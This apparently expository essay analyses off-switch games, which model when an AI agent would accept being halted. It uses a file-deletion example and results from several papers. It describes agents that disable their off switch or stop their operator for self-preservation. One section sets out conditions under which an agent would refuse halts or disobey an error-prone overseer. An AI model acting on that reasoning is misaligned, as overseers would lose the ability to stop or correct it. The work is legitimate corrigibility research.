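# Off-switch games: when an AI system should accept being halted by a person or by another AI system

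## The off-switch game and why an agent might resist being stopped

An off-switch game is a small formal model of a decision an AI system faces when someone else can stop it. The system is considering an action but isn't certain how good the action would be for the people it serves. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let another party allow or stop the action. AI safety researchers use the model to work out when an agent that reasons about consequences would leave its off switch alone and when it would have a reason to bypass it.

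Suppose an AI agent manages a company's file storage. It has found a large set of old backups that nothing seems to read and is about to delete them to save money. An engineer watching the queue of pending jobs can press a button that stops the agent. The storage agent is the *acting agent*, and the company, whose interests the agent is meant to serve, is the *principal*. A *halt* is any instruction or mechanism that stops the agent's current action, temporarily or permanently. The *halting party* is whoever issues the halt. Here it is the engineer, but it could also be a second AI system that monitors the first. To *defer* is to wait and leave the decision to the halting party.

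U is the value of the deletion to the company. It is modestly positive if the backups are junk and very negative if the legal department will need them next month, and the agent doesn't know which is true. Switching off has value 0 because the files stay where they are.

### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common reply he hears from AI researchers when the risks of advanced AI come up. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he traces the idea to Alan Turing, who raised it without much faith in it.

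Suppose the designers had given the storage agent the cruder objective of freeing as many terabytes as possible. That objective doesn't mention survival, but a stopped agent frees no terabytes, so any plan that leaves the engineer able to stop the agent scores a little lower than the same plan with the off button disconnected. If disconnecting the button is easy, an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will do so.

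The general form of this argument goes back to Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a "drive" as a tendency that a goal-seeking system will show unless its designers explicitly counteract it, and lists self-protection as one. His standard example is a robot whose utility function (the score it assigns to outcomes) rewards winning chess games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that the robot wins no games in a future where someone has unplugged it, so that future gets a very low score. Maximising the expected score therefore produces a subgoal of staying plugged in. If the roboticist keeps trying to pull the plug, the robot develops a subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, because nothing in the chess score counts against doing so.

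Russell gives the example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he writes that such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch because it can't achieve its purpose if it is dead. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, had objected that AI systems will have no self-preservation instinct unless people build one in. Russell answers that nobody needs to, because self-preservation arises as a subgoal of any objective people give the system.

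Not every agent with a goal has a reason to resist being stopped. The agent must choose its plans by their predicted effect on the goal, and it must predict that a halt would leave the goal worse served. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state this second condition explicitly for an agent that makes paperclips, which protects itself if it predicts fewer paperclips without it. A coffee robot that expects an identical robot to take over loses nothing by stopping, and a ten-second pause delays its work by only ten seconds. The goal must also contain nothing that weighs against interfering with the halt. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, grants that the reasoning fails for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, though he thinks these are irrelevant to most real systems.

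Benson-Tilsen and Soares also tried to formalise the wider argument mathematically. In their model, an agent spends resources to act across several regions of a universe. Since extra resources can only widen its choices, the agent takes them wherever doing so uses few resources, even from regions whose state it doesn't care about, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason to hold back. This result is about resources, and they claim it only "insofar as these simple models apply to reality". The self-preservation argument needs much less mathematics, and it is hard to fault as a claim about agents that maximise a fixed goal. Whether a given trained system is such an agent is a separate empirical question.

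### The structure of the game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, published in conference proceedings in 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth colleague replaced the fixed-goal agent with one that aims at value for a human but is unsure what that value is. The human can't remove this uncertainty in advance by writing down her preferences, because people can't state objectives for complex systems completely and correctly. Even an agent that knew her preferences perfectly would still need an off switch, because it may lack some fact that she has. The storage agent might know exactly how much the company hates losing legal records and still not know that these backups contain any.

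The game has one round. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing oversight by disabling the switch or by any other means.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can wait, which means telling the human what it proposes to do and leaving the switch in working order.

If the agent waits, the human can either halt it or let it take the action it announced. This human is the *overseer*. In the basic game she is also the principal, so U measures what is good for her. The storage case fits this game only if we imagine that the engineer owns the company.

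| Agent's choice | Overseer would halt | Overseer would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, the value to the human, so their interests do not conflict. The overseer's choice affects the outcome only in the top row. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the model covers any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human, not only off switches.

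The table also assumes that disabling the switch and waiting for the human use no time or resources, and that there is only one human and one agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their model the human's response is the agent's only source of further information about U. An agent with other sources might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide.

### The incentive to wait

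The quantity to watch is the agent's *incentive to wait*, written Δ. In words, it is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the other two options. As a formula:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

E[...] is an average over the agent's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows the action when its value is U. The first term is the value of waiting, since an allowed action yields U and a halted one yields 0. In the second term, acting at once is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, and the agent would take whichever is larger. (The sentence that introduces Δ in the paper describes it as the gap between acting and the next best option. That doesn't match the formula, and the formula is what the results use.)

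The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from the paper. Suppose the storage agent gives probability 0.8 to the backups being junk, with U = 10, and probability 0.2 to someone needing them, with U = −30. Deleting them at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the overseer knows which case holds, she allows the harmless deletion and halts the harmful one. Waiting for her is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so Δ = 8 − 2 = 6. The agent gains by asking even though it expects the deletion to be a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the overseer is perfectly rational.

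The same formula rearranges into the smaller of two gains:

Δ = min{E[−U · (1 − π(U))], E[U · π(U)]}

The left-hand expression is the gain from waiting rather than acting at once, which equals the harm that halts prevent minus any good they block. In the example it is 0.2 × 30 = 6. The right-hand expression is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, which equals the net value of whatever the overseer lets through, here 8. Waiting has to beat both alternatives, so its advantage over the better one is the smaller gain, 6.

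An agent is *corrigible* if it is willing to let others stop or correct it. In these games, this means that the agent weakly prefers waiting to both acting and switching itself off, so Δ is zero or more. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist. They also want it to avoid deceiving its programmers and to repair safety measures that break. Their definition is broader, so an agent could be corrigible in the game's sense without meeting it.

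The chess robot is a special case of the game, an agent with no doubt about U. Suppose the storage agent were certain that U = 10 and put the chance of a halt at q. Waiting would be worth 10 × (1 − q), acting would be worth 10, and Δ would be −10q. Any chance of a halt makes waiting the worse choice, and the agent is indifferent only if it is sure the overseer would let it proceed.

### A halt that ignores U

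For the agent to wait, it must be uncertain about U, and the halt must depend on U. If a coin flip or a faulty timer controls the halt instead of the overseer, the action goes ahead with some fixed probability p. Because p doesn't depend on U, the value of waiting is p × E[U].

If E[U] is positive, acting at once is worth E[U], and waiting is worth only a fraction of it. If E[U] is negative, the agent does better to switch itself off, because waiting risks letting a bad action through. Waiting therefore never beats the best alternative (Δ is never positive), and it ties only in the trivial cases where E[U] is zero or the random process always does what the agent would have done anyway.

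In the earlier invented example, E[U] = 2. If a fair coin decides whether to halt the agent, waiting is worth 1 and Δ = −1. If a random process halts it one time in ten, waiting is worth 1.8 and Δ = −0.2, so even a rare random halt gives the agent a small reason to get rid of the switch. The agent is as unsure about the backups as it was with the well-informed overseer, but waiting is now worth 1.8 instead of 8.

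A standard fact about decision-making explains the drop. If an agent can learn nothing more about its objective, it can replace its uncertainty with an average and its best choice will be the same. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that this shortcut stops being valid once further evidence about the objective can arrive. A halt by an informed overseer is such evidence, because the agent can infer from it that U is −30. The agent learns nothing about U from a lightning strike, so it has only the average of 2 to use.

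This somewhat weakens the idea that having a person at the button is enough. In the game, an overseer who halts jobs because her shift is ending, or to meet a quota of one job in twenty, is equivalent to the coin. The company might still want its agent to stop for her.

### Three questions inside the word "should"

Whether the agent *should* stop for her depends on what the word is asking.

We can use the off-switch game to work out what a rational agent would do, given its beliefs and its aim of serving the principal. The sign of Δ determines whether the agent would wait, and it would not wait for the overseer with the quota.

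The off-switch game can also help answer what a designer should build, given that the agent's beliefs may be wrong. If a bug makes the storage agent certain that every backup is junk, acting at once is rational given that belief, but its designer would want to be able to stop it. Making the agent less certain can help. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer programming an agent for an unknown customer, greater uncertainty raised Δ, the agent's incentive to defer, but the customer got the most value when the agent's uncertainty matched what its evidence warranted. Uncertainty beyond that level made the agent more deferential but less useful.

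*Authority* is the halting party's standing to stop the agent on the principal's behalf, and it is distinct from being right about U. An intruder who has learned from the legal department's email that the backups matter may press the button to stop their deletion. He is right about U but has no authority. The company's head of IT has that authority, even if she stops the deletion only because she has mistaken it for another job.

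The basic game can't represent either case, because its overseer is the principal and nobody else can reach the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their human to a company and their agent to an employee, but some person or system has to press the button in the company's name. The definition from Soares and colleagues does address authority, since it makes the creators' view of what counts as a correction decisive, whether or not they are right. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more flexible, proposing that the agent not prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different behaviour. Who is making the request could be one of those circumstances.

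There are three main positions on when an agent should accept a halt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that it should accept because the halt indicates that the action is probably worse for the principal than the agent had estimated. A second view is that it should accept only when the halting party knows enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) supports this view by proving that an agent can have reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. A third view is that the agent should always accept, whatever value it assigns to the action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to secure this through the utilities that designers give the agent, without relying on the agent's doubts about what people want.

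## The case for accepting a halt because it carries information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent that aims at its principal's good has its own reason to leave the off switch alone. A halt is evidence that the planned action would do harm, so the agent serves its aim better by stopping. At its strongest, this position needs no separate rule about obeying halts. A rule can have gaps, and a capable agent that gains nothing from the rule may have a reason to look for them, but an agent that expects to serve its principal better with the switch connected has no such reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that earlier work by Soares and colleagues could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Almost any small advantage could tip an indifferent agent towards disabling the switch, whereas an agent in the off-switch game can strictly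 prefer to wait.

The storage agent now faces a smaller possible loss than before. With probability 0.8 the backups are junk and U = +10. With probability 0.2 the legal department needs them and U = −20. (All the storage agent's numbers are invented, and the results calculated from them are not from any paper.) Deleting the files at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for an overseer who always chooses correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so Δ, the incentive to wait, is 8 − 4 = 4.

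### Why a perfectly rational overseer is worth waiting for

A perfectly rational overseer allows the action when U ≥ 0 and halts it when U < 0, so π(U) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that with such an overseer Δ is never negative, and is positive if the agent thinks U could have either sign.

With this overseer, π(U) · U equals U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the same as max{U, 0}, so waiting is worth E[max{U, 0}]. Since max{U, 0} is always at least as large as both U and 0, its expected value is at least as large as both E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is therefore at least as good as the better of those two options, so Δ ≥ 0.

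To see when Δ is above zero, compare waiting with each alternative separately:

- Waiting beats acting at once by Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the chance that the action is harmful times the average harm if it is.
- Waiting beats switching off by Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the chance that the action is good times the average benefit if it is.

Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, and both are above zero if U could be positive or negative. For the storage agent, the amounts are 4 and 8.

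Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who uses it well, because she can always ignore it. An agent that could look up U before choosing would act when U is positive and switch off when U is negative, earning E[max{U, 0}], exactly what it earns by waiting for the rational overseer. Δ, which is 4 in the example, is therefore the most that the agent should be willing to give up to learn U. The overseer reveals only the sign of U, but that is all the agent needs to choose between acting and stopping.

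The theorem holds even when the agent has little doubt. Suppose it is 99% sure that the backups are junk. Deleting them at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so Δ is 0.2 and the agent still does slightly better by waiting.

The theorem requires the overseer's choice to follow U itself. If she sees only part of the situation, she may not manage that, however well she reasons.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

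Suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the backups are junk. If the agent waits, it deletes junk files with probability 1 − e and needed files with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is still worth 4, so waiting is better only if the error rate e is below 1/3. With an error rate of 0.1, waiting is worth 6.8. At 0.4, it is worth 3.2, so the agent does better to delete the files without asking.

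A halt convinces the agent that it shouldn't delete the files only if e is below the limit of 1/3. If e = 0.1, the overseer correctly halts the deletion of needed files with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and mistakenly halts the deletion of junk with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. About 69% of her halts therefore protect needed files, and the agent should lower its estimate of the deletion's value from +4 to about −10.8, so it agrees with the halt. The estimate after a halt is 0 at e = 1/3 and about +1.8 at e = 0.4, where the agent would be stopping against its own judgement.

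The same relation holds for any beliefs and any overseer, provided E[U] is positive. It follows from the formula for Δ as the smaller of two gains:

Δ = Pr(halt) × (−E[U | halt])

The agent gains from leaving the switch connected only if a halt would lead it to expect harm from the action. With e = 0.1, the formula gives 0.26 × 10.8, or about 2.8, which matches 6.8 − 4. I think this is the clearest statement of the information view, and it also shows how much the view depends on the overseer's reliability.

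A more confident agent should tolerate far fewer mistakes by the overseer. If the agent is 99% sure that the backups are junk, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and acting at once is worth 9.7, so it should wait only if the overseer errs less than 2% of the time. An engineer clearing a long queue of jobs at the end of a shift could easily err more often than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes bypass a poor overseer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault or respond to one sensibly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives the example of stock trading in milliseconds, where a person can't process the data quickly enough to choose well.

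Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covers the extreme case of an agent with no doubt at all. If the agent is certain that U equals some number u, the definition of Δ becomes

Δ = π(u) · u − max{u, 0}

If u is positive, this equals −u · (1 − π(u)), the loss from good actions that the overseer wrongly halts. If u is negative, it equals u · π(u), the harm from bad actions that she wrongly allows. Both expressions are negative unless the overseer is sure to choose correctly, in which case they are zero. An agent that is certain of u therefore has no reason to resist a perfectly rational overseer, but it has a reason to bypass any overseer who might make a mistake.

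The equation in the paper's proof appears to have these two cases swapped. As written, Δ could never be negative, which would contradict the corollary. The corollary is correct, but it is awkward for a safety argument, because designers would most want to stop an agent that is certain and wrong.

### The formula for Gaussian beliefs

A fixed error rate ignores the stakes, and people are usually less likely to make a mistake when a lot depends on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an overseer who allows the action with probability

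π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone the overseer is. She is perfectly rational at β = 0, and her choices approach a coin flip as β grows. At β = 1, she allows an action worth +3 about 95% of the time, an action worth +1 about 73% of the time, and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

They also assume that the agent's beliefs about U follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is what the agent expects from acting at once, and σ measures how unsure it is. Theorem 2 then gives

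Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the chance of permission rises with U, and E[π′] is the average slope over the agent's beliefs. C is a correction, in which the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so a correction is a halt and Pr(C) = 1 − E[π]. If μ is negative, the agent would have switched itself off, so a correction is permission to act and Pr(C) = E[π]. |μ| is the absolute value of μ.

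The derivation starts from the value of waiting, E[U · π(U)]. For a Gaussian variable, a standard identity known as Stein's lemma splits this average in two:

E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]

The identity comes from integration by parts. The slope of the Gaussian density at U equals −(U − μ)/σ² times the density, so the average of (U − μ) · π(U) equals the average of σ² · π′(U).

To get Δ, subtract the value of the better alternative, max{μ, 0}. If μ is positive, the terms containing μ come to μ · E[π] − μ, which is −μ · Pr(C). If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and μ · E[π] is already −|μ| · Pr(C). Both cases give the theorem. (The paper's proof sketch swaps the two cases here as well, but its final formula is correct.)

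If halts had nothing to do with U, as with a faulty timer, the agent would lose |μ| · Pr(C) by waiting. Because halts do depend on U, waiting also gains the agent σ² · E[π′]. If the overseer is, on average, more likely to halt better actions, E[π′] is negative and waiting can't be the best choice.

For the overseer with error parameter β, the slope π′ equals π(1 − π)/β, so a large β shrinks the gain from waiting. The gain also shrinks when the overseer nearly always gives the same answer, because π(1 − π) is close to zero when π is close to 0 or 1. For example, the agent has little reason to consult an engineer who approves almost every job, good or bad.

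### The exact point where waiting stops paying

Theorem 2 doesn't directly show when Δ changes sign, because E[π′] and Pr(C) themselves depend on μ and σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary as a step towards their results on groups of agents. For Gaussian beliefs and an overseer with error parameter β, Δ is zero or more if and only if

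|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Their proof needs to cover only positive μ. This overseer is as likely to halt a gain of a given size as to allow a loss of the same size, so reversing the sign of μ leaves Δ unchanged. For positive μ, Δ is minus the average of U / (1 + exp(U/β)), and the proof rewrites part of that expression:

1 / (1 + exp(U/β)) = exp(−U/2β) / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β))

Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(−U/2β) gives a positive constant times another Gaussian, with the same width and a mean lower by σ²/(2β). Δ is therefore a negative constant times the average, over this new Gaussian, of U divided by a positive quantity that is the same for U and −U. That average has the same sign as the new mean, μ − σ²/(2β), so Δ is positive when μ is below σ²/(2β), zero when they are equal and negative when μ is above it.

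The table shows how Δ changes for an agent with μ = 0.48 and σ = 1 as the overseer becomes less reliable. The values are new calculations from the formulas, not figures from either paper.

| Overseer's error parameter β | Largest positive μ at which waiting is optimal | Δ at μ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfectly rational) | No limit | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
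| Infinite (coin flip) | 0 | −0.24 |

At β = 1 the agent still prefers to wait, but by so little that almost any cost of asking would change its choice.

The limit is proportional to the square of σ, so doubling the agent's uncertainty quadruples the largest μ at which it will wait. If the agent at β = 1 learns a little more about its principal and σ falls from 1 to 0.97, the limit falls to about 0.47, and with μ still at 0.48 the agent now acts without asking. If its beliefs are sound, this is better for the principal. But the incentive to defer weakens as the agent learns, so designers can't count on it to last.

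### Other models of the overseer

Gaussian beliefs make the algebra manageable, but they fit the storage agent badly, since its files are either junk or needed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption and allows any beliefs about U and any pattern of mistakes. Five numbers then determine the agent's choice:

- the probability that the action is good
- the average gain if it is good
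- the average loss if it is bad
- the overseer's chance of choosing correctly when the action is good
- her chance of choosing correctly when it is bad

For the storage agent, an increase in the overseer's rate of unnecessary halts reduces the value of waiting twice as much as an equal increase in her rate of missed harmful deletions. Let f be the chance that she halts a harmless deletion and m the chance that she misses a harmful one. Waiting is then worth 8 × (1 − f) − 4m, which is better than acting at once when 2f + m is below 1. If she catches every harmful deletion but also halts half the harmless ones, the agent is indifferent. Waiting is worth 6, compared with 4 for acting at once, if she misses half the harmful deletions but never halts a harmless one.

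(These formulas follow the proof in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. The theorem itself has the overseer's chance of being right about a bad action where the proof has her chance of being wrong, and the paper's condition for preferring to act can never hold as written.)

That analysis treats a mistaken human as a rational player who, with some probability, is trying to minimise her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The objection has little force when there are only two options, because minimising utility is then the same as making the wrong choice. Their stronger objection is that the agent in that model starts with its beliefs and never learns anything from the human's preferences.

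In their own version, the human first sends the agent a message consisting of her choices between pairs of options. Their illustration is a cook choosing between risottos with different amounts of butter. The agent fits a statistical model to these choices, which gives it an estimate of her utility and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It then considers replacing the current option with a new one, and can make the change, do nothing or defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove the following pattern:

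| | Human is perfectly rational | Human makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is certain of her utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| Agent is uncertain of her utility | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least as high as the alternatives |

This matches Theorem 1 and Corollary 1, with beliefs that the agent has learned from data. The conclusion also holds if the person errs because she can't tell apart options whose values are close, rather than because she chooses at random. The agent still has to be uncertain to stay reliably under her supervision.

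They then ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 error-prone choices. An agent that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Agents using three other methods, all of which kept some measure of uncertainty, sometimes deferred and made similar decisions to one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give no measure of uncertainty. The simulations illustrate the theorem more than they add evidence for it, since an agent with a single estimate is the certain agent of Corollary 1. Benavoli and colleagues also count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, although an agent can act without asking and leave the switch working.

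Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens when asking the human has a downside. An agent that is certain of her utility then never defers, even when she is perfectly rational, because it has nothing to gain from her answer. An uncertain agent asks only if the expected gain outweighs the downside. The storage agent that is 99% sure gains 0.2 by waiting, so it should stop asking once an interruption loses the company more than that. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the agent for communicating with them.

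A person can also look unreliable without making a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone with several competing aims who finds two options incomparable. For example, an overseer might care about both storage costs and legal risk but have no settled way to trade one against the other. If the system forces her to choose, she may halt a deletion on Monday and allow the same deletion on Tuesday.

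Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person with several utility functions will appear to make errors if the agent assumes she has only one. Apparent errors weaken the agent's incentive to wait for her, so it could start to bypass her because it has misunderstood her. They propose letting people report that they can't choose, and having the agent learn several utilities instead of one. They point out that the usual method of training language models on human preferences doesn't let people report this, because it makes them pick one of two answers.

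### The cost of too much uncertainty

Since uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait, a designer might try to make the agent doubt more than its evidence warrants. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer could do this by programming the agent to treat its information about a customer as less accurate than it is. They find that this reduces the customer's benefit, even though extra doubt does no harm in the simplest version of the game. In that version, the overseer is perfectly rational and asking has no drawbacks, so waiting already gives the best possible result.

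Extra doubt does harm when the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the evidence warrants 99% confidence that the backups are junk, and the overseer errs 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.7 on average, and waiting is worth 8.89. If the designer lowers the agent's confidence to 80%, the agent will wait, and the company will lose an average of 0.81.

Overconfidence can lead to a larger loss. If the evidence warrants 80% confidence but the agent is 99% sure, it deletes the files at once, and the company gets 4 instead of the 6.8 it would get if the agent waited, a loss of 2.8. With these numbers, a designer who doesn't know how well the agent's confidence tracks its evidence has good reason to make the agent too doubtful rather than too confident.

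Extra doubt also makes the agent worse at choosing what to propose. Suppose there are five sets of backups, one junk and four needed. The overseer never makes a mistake, but in this game she can't suggest a better proposal when she halts a bad one. An agent that knows which set is junk proposes deleting it and earns 10. If the designer makes the agent ignore this evidence, it picks a set at random. It is right one time in five and the overseer halts it the other four times, so it earns 2 on average. Its incentive to wait has risen from 0 to 2, but the company has lost most of the agent's benefit. With ten sets, only one of them junk, the agent would earn 1 on average.

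Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of actions available to their agent. The more options it had, the more value the customer lost for a given incentive to wait. They infer that as agents' decisions become more complex, it will probably be harder to give them a reason to accept oversight. An agent that manages files or writes software chooses each step from very many possible actions, so keeping it deferential by making it doubt everything would make it much less useful.

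## The case for refusing when the agent knows more

The information argument for accepting a halt also gives a reason to refuse one. An agent that waits only because its overseer's choices serve the principal has no reason to wait when they don't. If the storage agent has good reason to think the engineer is halting a harmless deletion, the company loses something each time the agent accepts the halt, so an agent built to serve the company should sometimes go ahead. The agent in this argument refuses for the principal's sake and has no interest in its own survival.

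Refusal is easiest to accept when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. With σ = 0.5 and β = 2 (invented numbers for a confident car and an erratic child), the limit of σ²/(2β) means the car should wait only if it expects driving on to be worth less than about 0.06. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

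The toddler is an easy case because the car's designers can foresee the problem and leave the button out. A competent adult who sometimes makes mistakes is a harder case, as is one who reasons perfectly but lacks a fact that the agent has.

### What full obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied an adult overseer who sometimes makes mistakes. In their model, the overseer gives the agent an order at each step, and the agent decides whether to follow it. Every action has a list of features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The overseer knows the weights, which express her preferences, but the agent doesn't. She orders better actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter β, like the one in the off-switch game, determines how error-prone she is.

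The agent treats each order as evidence about the weights and updates its estimate of them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. It then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. Milli and colleagues compare this agent with a blindly obedient one that follows the latest order. Both agents hear the order before they choose, whereas the agent in the off-switch game has to decide whether to listen.

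They measure the value of disobedience by the *autonomy advantage*, the extra value the agent expects to produce compared with following the order. (They write it as Δ, but it is different from the incentive to wait.) They prove that the autonomy advantage is never negative for an agent that has a correct model and averages properly over what it has learned from the orders. Such an agent can always follow the order, so it does something else only when it expects a better result. Blind obedience is optimal only if the overseer always orders the best action.

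Suppose half of the storage agent's jobs are worth +10 and half −10, and the engineer gives the right order 70% of the time. An agent that follows every order earns 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 2 per job. An agent that has learned to recognise the good jobs earns 5, so its autonomy advantage is 3, and it disobeys 30% of her orders. If she is right 90% of the time, the advantage falls to 1 and the agent disobeys 10% of her orders. (These figures are invented too.)

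This matches the general result that an agent whose estimate converges on the truth eventually follows an order only when the order is the best one. The agent can gain more from disobeying a less reliable overseer in the long run, but it also learns less from her orders, so the gain arrives more slowly.

### When the agent has the wrong model

All of this assumes that the agent's list of features is right. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the list was wrong and the agent chose the weights that made the observed orders most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). When the list included irrelevant features, the agent obeyed more than it would have with the correct list and still did better than a blindly obedient agent. When the list left out features that the overseer cared about, the agent obeyed too little, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning that the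 company would have been better off with an agent that always obeyed.

A feature missing from the agent's model is dangerous because it makes a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose the storage agent's model includes the size and age of files but not whether a court has ordered the company to keep them. The engineer tells the agent to keep a large, old set of backups and delete a small, recent one. If large, old files are usually the ones that should be deleted, the agent will attribute her order to carelessness.

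Milli and colleagues give an example of an order that an agent optimising its estimate has no reason to carry out. The agent can take three actions, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and is ordered to take the middle one. No choice of weights makes that action better than both of the others. An order to do nothing could easily have this form, if the agent rates the actions on either side as exact opposites.

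How the agent learns also matters. An agent that uses the maximum likelihood estimate (with a cap on the size of the weights) follows the overseer's first order whenever any other agent of this type would. Its choices also stay the same if it is wrong about how error-prone she is, because a wrong β only scales all the weights equally. The theoretically optimal agent, by contrast, balances her orders against its prior beliefs, so if it thinks she is more careless than she is, it relies too little on her orders.

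Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to build a check. The agent obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it works out which weights best explain that order alone, and whether it would have chosen the ordered action under those weights. If the agent's model has the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes, even for an overseer who makes mistakes, as long as she rarely gives an order that no preferences could justify. If the answer is no too often, the agent concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this agent did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and just as well when none were. The check can't detect a wrong model that still explains the orders.

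### A rational overseer who lacks a fact

Making fewer mistakes wouldn't help an overseer who can't see what she is deciding about. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, models a human who makes no errors and gives each side information that the other may not have.

The game begins with a state of the world, drawn at random with probabilities that both sides know. The overseer and the agent each receive an observation that depends on the state. The moves are the same as in the basic game, and asking still doesn't reduce the payoff. Both sides still receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. A *policy* is a rule that gives a choice for each observation, and an *optimal policy pair* is a pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff.

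The main example is the File Deletion Game. An overseer wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent's deletion code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. Only the agent knows which it has. Not running the code is worth 0.

| Overseer sees | Agent sees legacy code | Agent sees modern code |
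|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits, so the overseer learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she halts it. On version 2.0, running it is worth −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

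Given those choices, waiting is a poor option for an agent that sees legacy code. The overseer halts it on version 1.0, where running the code would have gained 3, and allows it on version 2.0, where running the code loses 1. She is wrong in both cases, although she reasons perfectly from what she knows. Waiting is therefore worth −0.5, while running the code at once is worth +1, so Δ is −1.5. Even a coin flip would be better than asking her, at +0.5. With modern code she is right in both cases, so waiting is worth 2.5, while the alternatives are worth 0.

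The agent should therefore run legacy code at once and wait when the code is modern, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The next table confirms that no policy does better by giving the payoff for each of the agent's nine policies when the overseer makes her best reply. The values 1 and 1.75 are in the paper, and the other seven are new calculations.

| | Modern: run at once | Modern: wait | Modern: switch off |
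|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy: run at once** | 0.5 | **1.75** | 0.5 |
| **Legacy: wait** | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Legacy: switch off** | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

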